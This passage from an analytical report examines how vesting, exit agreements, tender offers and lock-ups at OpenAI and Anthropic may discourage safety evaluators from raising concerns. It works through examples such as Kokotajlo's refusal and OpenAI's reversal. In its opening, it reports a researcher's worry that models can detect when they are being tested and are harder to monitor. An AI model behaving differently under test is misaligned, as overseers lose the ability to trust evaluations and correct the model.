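Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight, and he worried that models were becoming harder to monitor and could detect when they were being tested. His announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon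 was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

Neither Mills nor Fortune gives the size of Coxon's grant. If it was $4 million over four years, he gave up $333,000 that he had already worked for. If he had stayed two more months, until November, when Anthropic listed, he would have reached the cliff and vested a total of $500,000. The other $3.5 million would have lapsed even if he had waited for the cliff and then left, so most of what he gave up did not depend on the cliff.

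His decision shows that a cliff does not stop everyone from leaving early, and giving up his Anthropic equity made his warning more believable. His OpenAI equity complicates this a little, because he could gain if Anthropic's troubles helped OpenAI, but he criticised both companies. Holding it may also have made it easier for him to leave before the cliff.

One resignation cannot show how often vesting keeps people quiet, because researchers who have the same worries but wait for their vesting date, or decide to stay, don't give interviews. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly from Google, resigned over safety after years in their jobs, and presumably after their stock had vested. They may have been waiting for it to vest, but a simpler explanation is that they became worried later.

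Coxon's case is also a poor test of what happens to internal safety staff who object. He was not responsible for approving or rejecting a model, and he described no retaliation. The colleagues who publicly agreed with him were in a position closer to an evaluator's, since they kept their jobs and still depended on the company for future grants. Their next performance reviews would be better evidence than his departure, but companies don't publish them.

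### Accelerated vesting and good-leaver terms

Senior executives usually negotiate better exit terms than other staff. Their contracts commonly provide that some or all of their unvested equity vests early (accelerated vesting) if the company dismisses them without "cause" or they resign for "good reason". Cause generally means serious misconduct. Good reason usually means a large cut in pay, authority or duties, or a forced move to a distant office.

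Many contracts follow a model definition of "good reason" in American tax regulations. Under it, the executive must report the problem within 90 days, and the company then has at least 30 days to fix it. Acceleration may apply to the whole award or to a fixed period, such as the next 12 months of vesting. Many contracts accelerate the whole award only if a buyer takes over the company and the executive then loses the job, often within a year of the takeover.

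Twelve months of acceleration would be worth $5 million to the evaluator with $10 million unvested at month 24, but it would help only in some disputes. A head of evaluations whom the chief executive shut out of release reviews could argue that the job had lost much of its authority. They would probably have no claim if the company released a model against their advice but left their duties unchanged.

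Companies usually require a departing executive to give up legal claims before the equity vests, and the same agreement may include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company. A company can therefore use accelerated vesting to buy an executive's silence, much as OpenAI's offer to Aschenbrenner would have bought his.

Banks defer much of their senior staff's bonuses for several years, partly in shares. Their plans typically treat people who leave because of ill health, redundancy or retirement as "good leavers", and some extend this to employees who resign after long service. A good leaver's deferred bonuses normally continue to vest on the original dates. Until then, the bank can still reduce or cancel them for misconduct that comes to light, and it may also cancel them if the person joins a competitor.

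Continued vesting could save the evaluator's whole $10 million, while 12 months of acceleration saves half. But the evaluator would depend on the former employer for two more years, which is awkward for someone who resigned to criticise it. Neither the usual executive terms nor the usual bank terms cover a resignation over safety, though a company could add a term that does. Many plans let the remuneration committee treat leavers not covered by the terms as good leavers at its discretion, so an evaluator who resigns in protest would have to request the money from directors who may have approved the release.

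## Profit participation units and the power to cancel vested pay

Employees can normally expect to keep vested equity whatever they say about the company, so c (the chance of losing vested pay for objecting) should be close to zero in the cost formula. OpenAI was an exception until 2024. Staff who left had to sign an exit agreement to keep their vested units, which banned them from criticising the company for life.

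### How a profit participation unit worked

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Investors in the subsidiary received a share of its profits up to a cap, and staff received a similar claim, the profit participation unit (PPU). The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, and by 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing the cap as a single-digit multiple. Staff units were reportedly capped at ten times their original value, so a $2 million grant could pay at most $20 million.

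Employees held their units in Aestas Management Company, which held matching units in Aestas, LLC. An OpenAI entity managed Aestas, LLC, which had a claim on the profits of OpenAI's business. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the company had no duty to make a profit and could reinvest all its cash, so a unit could vest and never pay anything.

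Holders could not transfer units without the company's consent. In practice, they had to wait for a tender offer to sell, and OpenAI's manager decided the price, the number of units and who could take part. Without a public market, the price in the latest sale was the best guide to a unit's value.

| | PPU | Share in a private company | RSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder has | A contractual claim on capped profits | Part-ownership of the company | A promise of a share |
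| Vote | None | Usually, though staff shares may have few rights | None until the share arrives |
| Transfer | Only with OpenAI's consent | Often needs the company's consent | Not possible before the share arrives |
| Cancellation after vesting | Possible on several grounds | Unusual, though buy-back rights are common | Unusual once the share arrives |

Sherwood News compares PPUs to profit interest units, an existing form of equity-like pay. Members of a limited liability company such as Aestas get most of their rights from their agreement, whereas shareholders also have rights under company law. The security of a vested PPU therefore depended on the terms of its contract.

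### What departing staff had to sign

The journalist Kelsey Piper made the exit terms public in two reports. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement on 17 May, and a follow-up in Vox five days later included the documents.

In the first document, the version of its termination letter for resignations, OpenAI (2024) told departing staff that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep any vested units. Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel, signed the letter. The grant paperwork that staff received on joining had also mentioned a general release, but few paid attention to it because the term usually means only a promise not to sue.

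The release lapsed if the employee did not sign it within seven days, and signing only let the employee keep units that had already vested. Companies commonly offer severance pay in exchange for signing a release, so a person who refuses loses only that extra money.

Employees who signed gave up legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. An evaluator fired for objecting to a model release would therefore have had to choose between suing over the firing and keeping the vested units.

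The release also contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. It covered any derogatory statement to a third party that was "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause made exceptions for legally protected rights and for dealings with government agencies, but not for accurate public warnings about safety. If OpenAI could establish a breach, even one committed years after signing, it was entitled to take back the equity and recover its legal costs.

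Another clause required the employee to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. Piper reported that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Current staff could not learn from former colleagues what terms they would face if they resigned. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were satisfied or because a contract required it.

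The secrecy also affected outside checks on OpenAI. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, is head of research at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a public list of former staff, she reported that OpenAI had only recently released her from the agreement.

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release for OpenAI. Vox found that the company resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. It refused one employee an extra week and warned another, who had asked for two weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". Most departing employees signed. When one refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers in which it threatened to exclude him from future share sales instead of cancelling his units.

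### Cancellation and forced redemption

OpenAI's power over vested units came from the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023. If departing employees did not deliver a release within 60 days, the agreement reduced their units to zero from the day they left and required them to return any payments received since that day. The agreement made this automatic, so OpenAI would not have needed to decide separately to punish anyone.

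The company could also cancel vested units at its discretion if it removed a member for "cause", or because it judged in good faith that keeping the person as a full member would seriously harm its interests. Vox described this power as covering anyone OpenAI dismissed. The Aestas agreement's wording is narrower, but it might still cover a public critic, since an executive could sincerely believe that the critic was harming the company.

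The third power was forced redemption, which let the company buy out a former employee's units at any time for their "fair market value". Former staff feared that this could be $0, the value they had reported to the tax authorities when the units were granted, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). Declaring a value of zero is normal for a claim on future profits, because it would pay nothing if the company closed on the day of the grant, but that would be a poor reason to set a price of $0 years later. OpenAI said that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

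Forced redemption can be costly even at a fair price, because the holder misses any later growth. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion in mid-2024 and at about $500 billion in October 2025. If the company had bought out $1 million of a former employee's units at the lower valuation, that person would have missed a rise to about $6.2 million, or somewhat less if new shares had diluted the units.

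Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray told CNBC that private companies generally keep wide discretion over buying back their equity. The two statements are compatible, since Brayley was talking about repurchases and Benton-Hayes about taking equity away. OpenAI's terms stand out because they combined cancellation with lifelong silence and secrecy.

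### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI forecasting and governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing the exit papers. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, or AI generally smarter than people.

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he was giving up would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later put its value at about $1.7 million. If both figures are right, the family had roughly $300,000 in other wealth. He was not rich enough to absorb the loss easily, and he had good reason to think c was close to 100%.

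Refusing to sign left Kokotajlo free to criticise the company and to disclose that he had refused, whereas anyone who had signed risked their equity by disclosing it. He still could not reveal technical secrets, because the papers he signed on joining bound him to confidentiality.

He kept the units because OpenAI changed its policy within weeks. The company backed down before the 60 days ran out, so his case is weak evidence about whether it would have carried out its threat. The case shows more clearly what a departing employee had to be willing to lose.

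### OpenAI's reversal

In response to Piper's first report, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, and a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company's team had noticed it about a month earlier.

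Altman's signature appears three times on the Aestas agreement, once for the manager and twice for the members under a power of attorney. This doesn't prove that he had read the cancellation clauses, since chief executives sign long documents that lawyers prepare. Even if he hadn't read them, that would not have protected a departing employee, who had to judge the risk from the papers and the emails about signing them.

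On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also removing the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and releasing most former staff from it. It did not release those whose clauses were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them.

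This left the forced redemption clause in place. A former employee wrote to OpenAI in late May to ask whether it would ever force people to sell their units, and had no answer when CNBC reported on the exchange in June. Later that month, OpenAI promised not to enforce the clause and to revise its documents to match, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It also loosened its rules on share sales by former staff.

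### Whether an unused threat does harm

Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units, its threat to do so could have raised former staff's estimate of c and so changed what they said.

Someone who has left has already lost their unvested pay and their job, so the expected cost of criticising the company is cV + (1 − c)dV. In the earlier invented example, the evaluator has $2 million of vested pay and the criticism lowers the share price by 1%. Suppose again that the criticism has a one in four chance of success, and that leavers value success at amounts spread evenly between zero and $10 million.

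| Leaver's estimate of c | Expected cost of criticising | Share of leavers who would speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20,000 | 99% |
| 5% | $119,000 | 95% |
| 50% | $1,010,000 | 60% |
| 95% | $1,901,000 | 24% |

A departing employee who has just read that their units will be reduced to zero unless they sign could reasonably put c at 95%. In this example, three quarters of such people would keep quiet.

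The fact that a company has never cancelled vested units is also weak evidence that it would not have carried out a threat to do so. If nearly everyone signs and stays silent, the company has almost nobody to punish. For example, if three out of 100 departing employees refuse to sign, and the company would cancel a refusing employee's units one time in three, there is still about a 30% chance that it never cancels any.

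The actions of former staff after the reversal fit this account. Seven former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, signed the "Right to Warn" letter, published on 4 June 2024, 12 days after the memo (CNBC, 2024). Four more OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The memo had reduced the risk to vested pay, but current employees could still lose their jobs and unvested equity. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked a court for permission to support part of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and accused the company of betraying its founding mission (Fortune, 2025).

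The timing doesn't prove that the memo caused either action. The letter was probably in preparation before the memo, the controversy gave people a new reason to speak, and Kokotajlo had never signed the release. The threat also didn't silence everyone. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, publicly criticised the company's safety culture on 17 May, before Altman's apology. But the number of departing employees who signed suggests that the threat did harm even though OpenAI never carried it out.

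A promise not to use such a power lowers c but may not bring it to zero. The former employee who wrote to OpenAI in late May, after its public apology, said that he and others still did not feel safe from retaliation through their vested equity. Deleting a clause from the contract protects people better than promising not to enforce it, since a later management could interpret the promise differently.

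### Terms at other developers

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements, though it did not connect them to vested equity. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had begun removing the terms in June. Anyone who had signed could now say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

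McCandlish conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal them. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic and later joined Google DeepMind, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention its existence or terms. Anthropic had since released him. Its agreements could therefore be as secret as OpenAI's, even though they put less money at risk. A departing Anthropic employee who refused $100,000 of severance would lose only that amount, while an OpenAI employee with $2 million of vested units could have lost all of it.

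In October 2024, in the second version of its safety policy, Anthropic added a commitment that any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns publicly and to disclose that the clause existed. This is narrower than a ban on such clauses, but it covers the statements that matter most for internal safety staff.

SpaceX was not an AI developer in March 2024, before its merger with xAI, but its terms were closer to OpenAI's. TechCrunch reported that month that SpaceX could buy back vested shares within six months of an employee's departure, and could pay nothing for them if it had dismissed the person for cause. OpenAI was therefore not the only large private company that could take vested equity for nothing.

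Vested pay is usually safer at a listed company such as Alphabet or Microsoft because the shares normally go to the employee's own brokerage account, where the employer can't easily cancel them or set their price. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should have a similar effect for its staff once they are free to sell. Unvested awards remain at risk in both cases.

### What OpenAI staff hold now

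OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure on 28 October 2025. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission and other interests as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all equity holders now own the same type of traditional stock, which rises in value with the company and has no profit cap. When the change took effect, the nonprofit held 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

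Staff now own part of the company instead of a contractual claim on its profits, which should make vested equity harder to cancel. Cancellation or forced redemption could still be possible, because a company can write buy-back rights into its stock agreements. *Our structure* does not cover those terms. OpenAI was still private in August 2026, when Calcalist reported on its latest tender offer, so staff still depended on the company for chances to sell.

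Jacob Coxon still held OpenAI equity when he criticised the company in September 2026, so he either thought OpenAI was unlikely to take it away or was willing to lose it.

Dismissed staff may be in a weaker position. In the week before 5 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and that they had not commented publicly. Her article gives no details of their equity or exit terms.

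Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI could have cancelled their vested units if it decided their conduct amounted to cause. An evaluator at OpenAI today would need to check whether the current stock agreement gives the company a similar power and how it defines cause. If it does give that power, and sharing a safety finding with an outside expert could count as cause, the evaluator's vested pay would still be at risk.

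## Tender offers, lock-ups and permission to sell

An employee whose vested shares cannot be cancelled may still be unable to sell them. Staff at a private company usually need its permission to sell, which it can give to some holders and refuse to others.

### How a tender offer works

Goldman's *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (2024) describes OpenAI's sale of staff shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank in December 2024. The sale shows who makes each decision in a tender offer.

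The company first finds a buyer and agrees on a price, usually close to that of the latest funding round. SoftBank paid $210 a share for OpenAI stock, in line with the $157 billion valuation OpenAI had reached that October. The two sides also agree on the pool, which is the most the buyer will spend and was $1.6 billion in SoftBank's case.

The company then decides who may sell and how much. OpenAI limited the sale to holders who had received their units more than two years earlier, about 400 current and former staff, and let each sell up to $10 million. They had until 24 December to decide. American rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, but they don't require a private company to include every holder.

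If holders offer more shares than the buyer wants, the company also decides who has to wait. The eligible stock was worth about $2 billion, and up to $400 million of it might have gone unsold. OpenAI guaranteed current employees the full $10 million but former employees only $2 million, so any shortfall would have fallen on former employees. If current staff had offered $1.4 billion of stock and former staff $500 million, the former staff could have sold only $200 million, or 40% of what they offered.

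The two-year holding period works like a second cliff. An evaluator with the $4 million grant from the earlier example, vesting monthly, has about $1.9 million vested after 23 months but cannot sell any of it. A month later the vested part qualifies for sale, but the next sale may be a year away.

Staff who miss a tender offer have few other ways to sell. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, handles trades only with the company's explicit approval. Anthropic also warned against unapproved transfers before its listing, according to Forge's *Anthropic IPO*.

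### What exclusion costs

Suppose a company excludes a former evaluator, who holds $2 million of vested shares, from every sale for four years, and the share price doesn't change. If the evaluator would need a return of 20% a year to make up for the wait and the risk of having so much in one company, the shares are worth about $960,000 to them today. They have lost more than half the value even though the company hasn't cancelled any shares. A 30% chance of exclusion would add about $310,000 to the expected cost of objecting, three times what the risk of cancellation added in the base case.

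A low cap on sales can keep someone dependent for even longer. A former employee with $10 million of shares who may sell $2 million a year needs five years to sell everything at a constant price. If the price rises 25% between sales, the remaining $8 million grows back to $10 million each time. The former employee is wealthy, but most of that wealth still depends on the company's success and its permission to sell.

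People who miss one sale can get a higher price in a later one. Someone whom OpenAI had kept out of the SoftBank sale could have sold in October 2025 for roughly double what SoftBank paid. Field's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* gives the October price as about $430 a unit. But nobody could have counted on that increase, and a person who has just lost a salary may need the money sooner.

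Excluding former employees from a tender offer is also easier to defend than cancelling their equity. A company can say that it wants to reward current employees, or that the buyer has limited funds. OpenAI turned to the threat of exclusion when a departing employee hired a lawyer to contest its exit papers.

### The November 2023 sale and the staff letter

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. A tender offer led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was then in its final stages. It valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and could have closed as early as December.

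Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. That night the sale looked safe again, as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back.

Talks with the board broke down over the weekend, and Microsoft hired Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to run a new AI research group. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft's offer to hire everyone at matching pay made the threat believable. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The tender offer took place early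 in 2024.

Money gave many of these people a reason to sign. The former employees' comments show that equity holders linked the sale to Altman's position. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed him, said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that some staff were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that few of the signatories wanted to work for Microsoft, so they may have signed to save OpenAI and their equity in it, without expecting to leave.

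The sale cannot explain all the signatures, however. OpenAI roughly doubled its staff during 2023 and had a 12-month cliff, so about half the employees probably had no vested units to sell. Even if all 70 or so people who didn't sign were recent recruits, more than four in five of the recent recruits signed. They may have cared about the future value of their equity, but they could not have been hoping to sell it that winter.

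Toner, who lost her board seat in the dispute and so is not a neutral witness, also mentioned attachment to colleagues, worry about jobs and belief in the work. She said staff heard that they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the destruction of the company, and that people were afraid to oppose him. Once most of the company had signed, a missing name would have been easy to notice, so some people may have signed more out of caution than loyalty.

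Ilya Sutskever's signature is the best evidence that fear of the company's collapse led people to sign. He had voted to dismiss Altman, so he probably did not sign out of personal loyalty. He wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. In a deposition in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. His testimony shows that the board badly misjudged the reaction, but not what caused it.

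Fear of collapse probably led more people to sign than the sale did, because it affected everyone, including those with nothing to sell. The motives are hard to separate, since a collapse would have ended the sale, the jobs and the research. The sale gave those who could take part an extra reason to want Altman back quickly.

An evaluator who objects while a sale is pending may face similar pressure from colleagues. If a safety warning had created a 5% chance of stopping the SoftBank sale, it would have reduced colleagues' expected proceeds by $80 million. Their actual loss would have been smaller because they would have kept their shares, but they would still have had good reason to ask the evaluator to wait until the sale closed.

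### OpenAI's rules for former staff

In June 2024, OpenAI changed its rules and promised not to force former staff to sell their units back. The next table compares the terms that CNBC found in company documents.

| | Before June 2024 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per person | $2 million for former staff and $10 million for current staff, in at least two sales | The same for both |
| Timing | Former staff typically sold months after current staff | Both take part in the same annual offers |
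| Former staff working for competitors | Excluded | Same terms as other former staff |
| Donation rounds | Probably for current staff only | Not addressed |

The old rule on competitors was a particular problem for safety researchers, because few other employers do similar work. An evaluator who lost a dispute at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic, the most obvious next employer, would have lost access to OpenAI's sales. Goldman notes that after the rule changed, even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI to start Anthropic, seemed to meet the conditions for the SoftBank sale.

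The one advantage OpenAI kept for current staff is priority when holders want to sell more shares than investors will buy. Dismissal can therefore still delay the sale of vested pay, though it no longer lowers the cap on sales. The evaluator also has to trust that the policy will last, since OpenAI announced it in a document posted on its equity software and could replace it the same way.

### The sales of 2025 and 2026

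In October 2025 OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of equity to investors. The company raised the cap per seller to $30 million and kept the two-year holding rule. It had authorised sales of more than $10 billion, but staff offered less than that, so giving current staff priority would have made little difference.

The higher cap helps people who already have a lot of vested equity. Recent recruits gain nothing from it until the two years are up, and they are likely to have the least savings to live on if they lose their jobs over an objection.

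*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which had paid its employees more than $9 billion. It had just filed draft papers for a stock market listing and was planning another sale at its March valuation of $730 billion. In August the company bought about $7 billion of shares from staff. When the employer is the buyer, no outside investor bargains over the price or terms, and the directors must find the cash in a budget that also pays for computing. This gives an executive who wants a smaller sale or narrower eligibility a respectable financial reason to ask for it.

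Anthropic has held fewer sales. It first bought back shares in May 2025, and it arranged an employee sale in early 2026 after a funding round that valued it at $350 billion. Wilson estimates that early employees and investors of the two companies had sold $14 billion of shares in total. Subtracting OpenAI's $9 billion leaves less than $5 billion for Anthropic, including sales by its investors.

Long gaps between sales can leave staff short of money even when their equity is growing. Wilson notes that some may also owe tax on shares they can't yet sell. This gives them a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company until the next sale.

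### Permission to donate

Some employees want to give their equity to charity. An American who donates shares directly can usually avoid tax on the shares' gain in value and deduct the gift from taxable income. OpenAI staff could donate equity directly only when the company opened a donation round.

OpenAI held rounds in 2021 and 2022. In early 2024 it told staff to expect another soon after that year's first tender offer, but then put it on hold indefinitely. Employees complained about the delay in company meetings and on Slack. In November 2025 the company announced a round for current and former staff, about 18 months late according to Field's source.

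People who had waited years then had much less time to decide than the 20 business days of a tender offer, although OpenAI strongly advised them to consult a tax or financial adviser. The lack of notice also left some with fewer units to donate, presumably because they had sold in October at about $430 a unit. By the donation round, OpenAI's units were worth about $483.

Field's source was especially troubled because OpenAI had used the chance to donate as a recruiting pitch. Anthropic has made a similar appeal by offering to match donations one for one, on up to 25% of an employee's grant. Such offers are likely to attract people who care about the effects of their work, including some who might object to a release. If the company can postpone the donation, it has some leverage even over an evaluator who doesn't want the money personally.

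### Anthropic's lock-up

After a company lists and its lock-up ends, staff can sell vested shares through a broker without asking their employer. A lock-up usually lasts 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, but Anthropic chose to release its shares in stages. The dates and amounts below come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), both of which draw on the final prospectus.

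| Date | Who may sell | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Current and former staff and consultants, and directors and officers other than founders | 10% of their locked-up holdings, up to 315 million shares |
| Four dates from 15 December to 2 February | Larger holders | About 1.3 billion shares |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Employees, among others | A further 35% for employees, out of 1.7 billion shares in all |
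| About 180 days after listing | Founders | 29% of their shares |

More shares become free roughly every two weeks after each later set of results, until none remain locked up.

Departed staff had the same access as current staff on the first day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes a draft that put current and departed staff in one group with a shared limit, and the final version kept this arrangement. This is more generous to departed staff than OpenAI's rule, which still favours current staff when a sale is full. Their access in the next release is less certain, since Novaknown mentions only employees there.

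The seven founders each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering itself, at $83 a share. This was about 1.4% of Dario Amodei's holding, so evaluators could sell a larger fraction of their stock than the chief executive they might have to challenge. But the evaluators took more risk on the price. A tenth of a holding worth $2 million at the offer price would have brought about $269,000 at the first public trade and $197,000 at the close on 24 November.

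Securities law can also delay sales. Under the model text in Cooley's *Shares eligible for future sale*, staff who received shares under a common exemption for private companies must wait 90 days after the prospectus before selling them under that exemption. Staff can sell shares from a newly registered employee plan sooner if the lock-up allows it.

A staged lock-up still ties up most of an evaluator's money for months. But its published timetable applies to whole groups of holders, so a manager cannot quietly exclude one critic from selling. Ordinary employees also don't have to report their trades publicly, as Novaknown notes, so an evaluator can sell shares and build up savings without appearing to lose confidence in the company.

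### Insider-trading limits on safety staff

Staff at a listed company may not trade on important information that the public lacks. Evaluators are likely to have such information more often than most colleagues. They may know long before investors that the next model has failed a safety test or that its release will slip by three months.

Listed companies commonly stop staff from trading in the weeks before quarterly results. Their lawyers can also ban trading by people who know about a sensitive project. An evaluator who discovers a serious problem may therefore be unable to sell their shares while they are considering resigning over it. Even after they leave, the law still restricts them from selling for as long as the information remains secret and important.

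Selling shares before warning the public is especially risky. If the warning lowers the share price, the sale could look like insider trading, even if the evaluator needed the money to live on. A careful evaluator may therefore have to keep the shares through the fall in price.

A preset trading plan offers a partial solution. An employee with no inside information gives a broker trading instructions, and the broker carries them out later regardless of what the employee has since learned. American rules make ordinary employees wait 30 days before the first trade. An evaluator who tests one unreleased model after another may still struggle to find a day when they have no inside information and can set up a plan.

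## Holding a stake in the company one checks

An evaluator whose shares have vested and can be sold has little to fear from the company's power over pay, especially if another job is easy to find. But they can still lose money by reporting a problem, because the finding may lower the price of their shares. External auditors avoid this ownership effect because they are not allowed to own shares in the companies they audit.

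### What a fall in the share price costs

Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, reports that some 5,300 Anthropic staff held about $232 billion of equity. A 1% fall from the offer price would therefore cost the average employee $440,000 before tax, nearly a year's pay for someone on a $500,000 salary.

Few people have a stake close to the average. The median employee has about $10 million, according to estimates Cameron cites, and would lose $100,000. An early hire with $100 million would lose $1 million. Fore cites a CNBC count of at least 400 people with $100 million or more.

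A finding could also lower the share price by more than 1%. *Whistle blowing target firm characteristics and economic consequences* measured how share prices reacted when employees publicly accused companies of financial misconduct. Over five days, the accused companies' shares fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market, and by 7.3% when the allegation concerned earnings management, which means arranging accounts or transactions to mislead investors about profits.

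| Value of holding | 1% fall | 2.8% fall | 7.3% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $10,000 | $28,000 | $73,000 |
| $10m | $100,000 | $280,000 | $730,000 |
| $44m | $440,000 | $1.2m | $3.2m |
| $100m | $1m | $2.8m | $7.3m |

An internal report that delays a model by a few weeks would probably affect the share price less than a public accusation of fraud. But investors have reason to care about such delays. EconoTimes reports that precautions against model theft delayed Anthropic's frontier training by more than a month, and that the company's prospectus warns safety measures may affect revenue growth.

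Ordinary price movements can be much larger than any of these. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, which took about $4.4 million off the average holding. Someone used to falls of that size may give little thought to a 1% fall.

More than a third of the $232 billion was in RSUs whose holders had not yet served the required time, so those holders face lock-in as well as the ownership effect. The total excludes any shares that staff already owned outright, which are the purest case of the ownership effect.

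The largest holdings probably belong to people with strong views about safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Early employees also received their equity when it was cheapest. They have the most to lose in dollars, though losing $1 million out of $100 million would hardly change how someone lives.

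### Staff options at companies accused of fraud

The best-known evidence that equity keeps ordinary employees quiet is Call, Kedia and Rajgopal's *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016). They used shareholder lawsuits to identify American companies accused of misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011. AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few…* (2016) puts the sample at 784 cases at 663 companies. The control group was every other company in a large database of executive pay.

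During the alleged misreporting, the accused companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their outstanding shares, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. Among the accused companies, those that had no whistleblower granted 2.44%, and those that had one granted 1.37%.

The researchers also compared each company with itself at other times, which helps to rule out lasting differences in industry or pay policy. Fortune (2017) reported that companies issued 14% more options while they were allegedly misreporting.

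These figures are consistent with executives buying silence, but also with other explanations. A company that is growing fast and short of cash may pay in options and also face pressure to exaggerate its results. In years of slower growth, it may grant fewer options and face less of that pressure. Options are also an inefficient way to buy silence, since executives would have to give them to thousands of people to reach the few who know about the fraud. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the study, called its evidence "largely circumstantial" and asked for research that rules out alternatives.

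Even if the options did keep people quiet, the study cannot show why, because it had no data on vesting periods. An employee with unvested options would lose them if dismissed, whatever happened to the share price. Employees may therefore have kept quiet more to avoid losing their options than to protect the value of the company's shares.

A later study partly supports the idea that equity affects how ordinary staff behave. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western report more earnings management at companies that had increased their staff options. The increase came through real business decisions, such as offering customers over-generous credit or making more goods than the company could sell. They found no similar link for accounting judgements, which executives control more closely. The link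 was weaker at companies with more independent boards and stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the result. This evidence is also correlational, and the researchers note that options encourage staff to work harder, which may outweigh the harm.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that employees exposed 17% of fraud cases, while the media and regulators outside the financial markets exposed 13% each. Auditors and analysts, who work on behalf of shareholders, together exposed 24%. The study describes employees, the media and these regulators as having no claim on the company's profits. That division is rough, because many employees own some stock, but the findings suggest that people can detect fraud well without a stake in the company.

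### Experiments with stock and options

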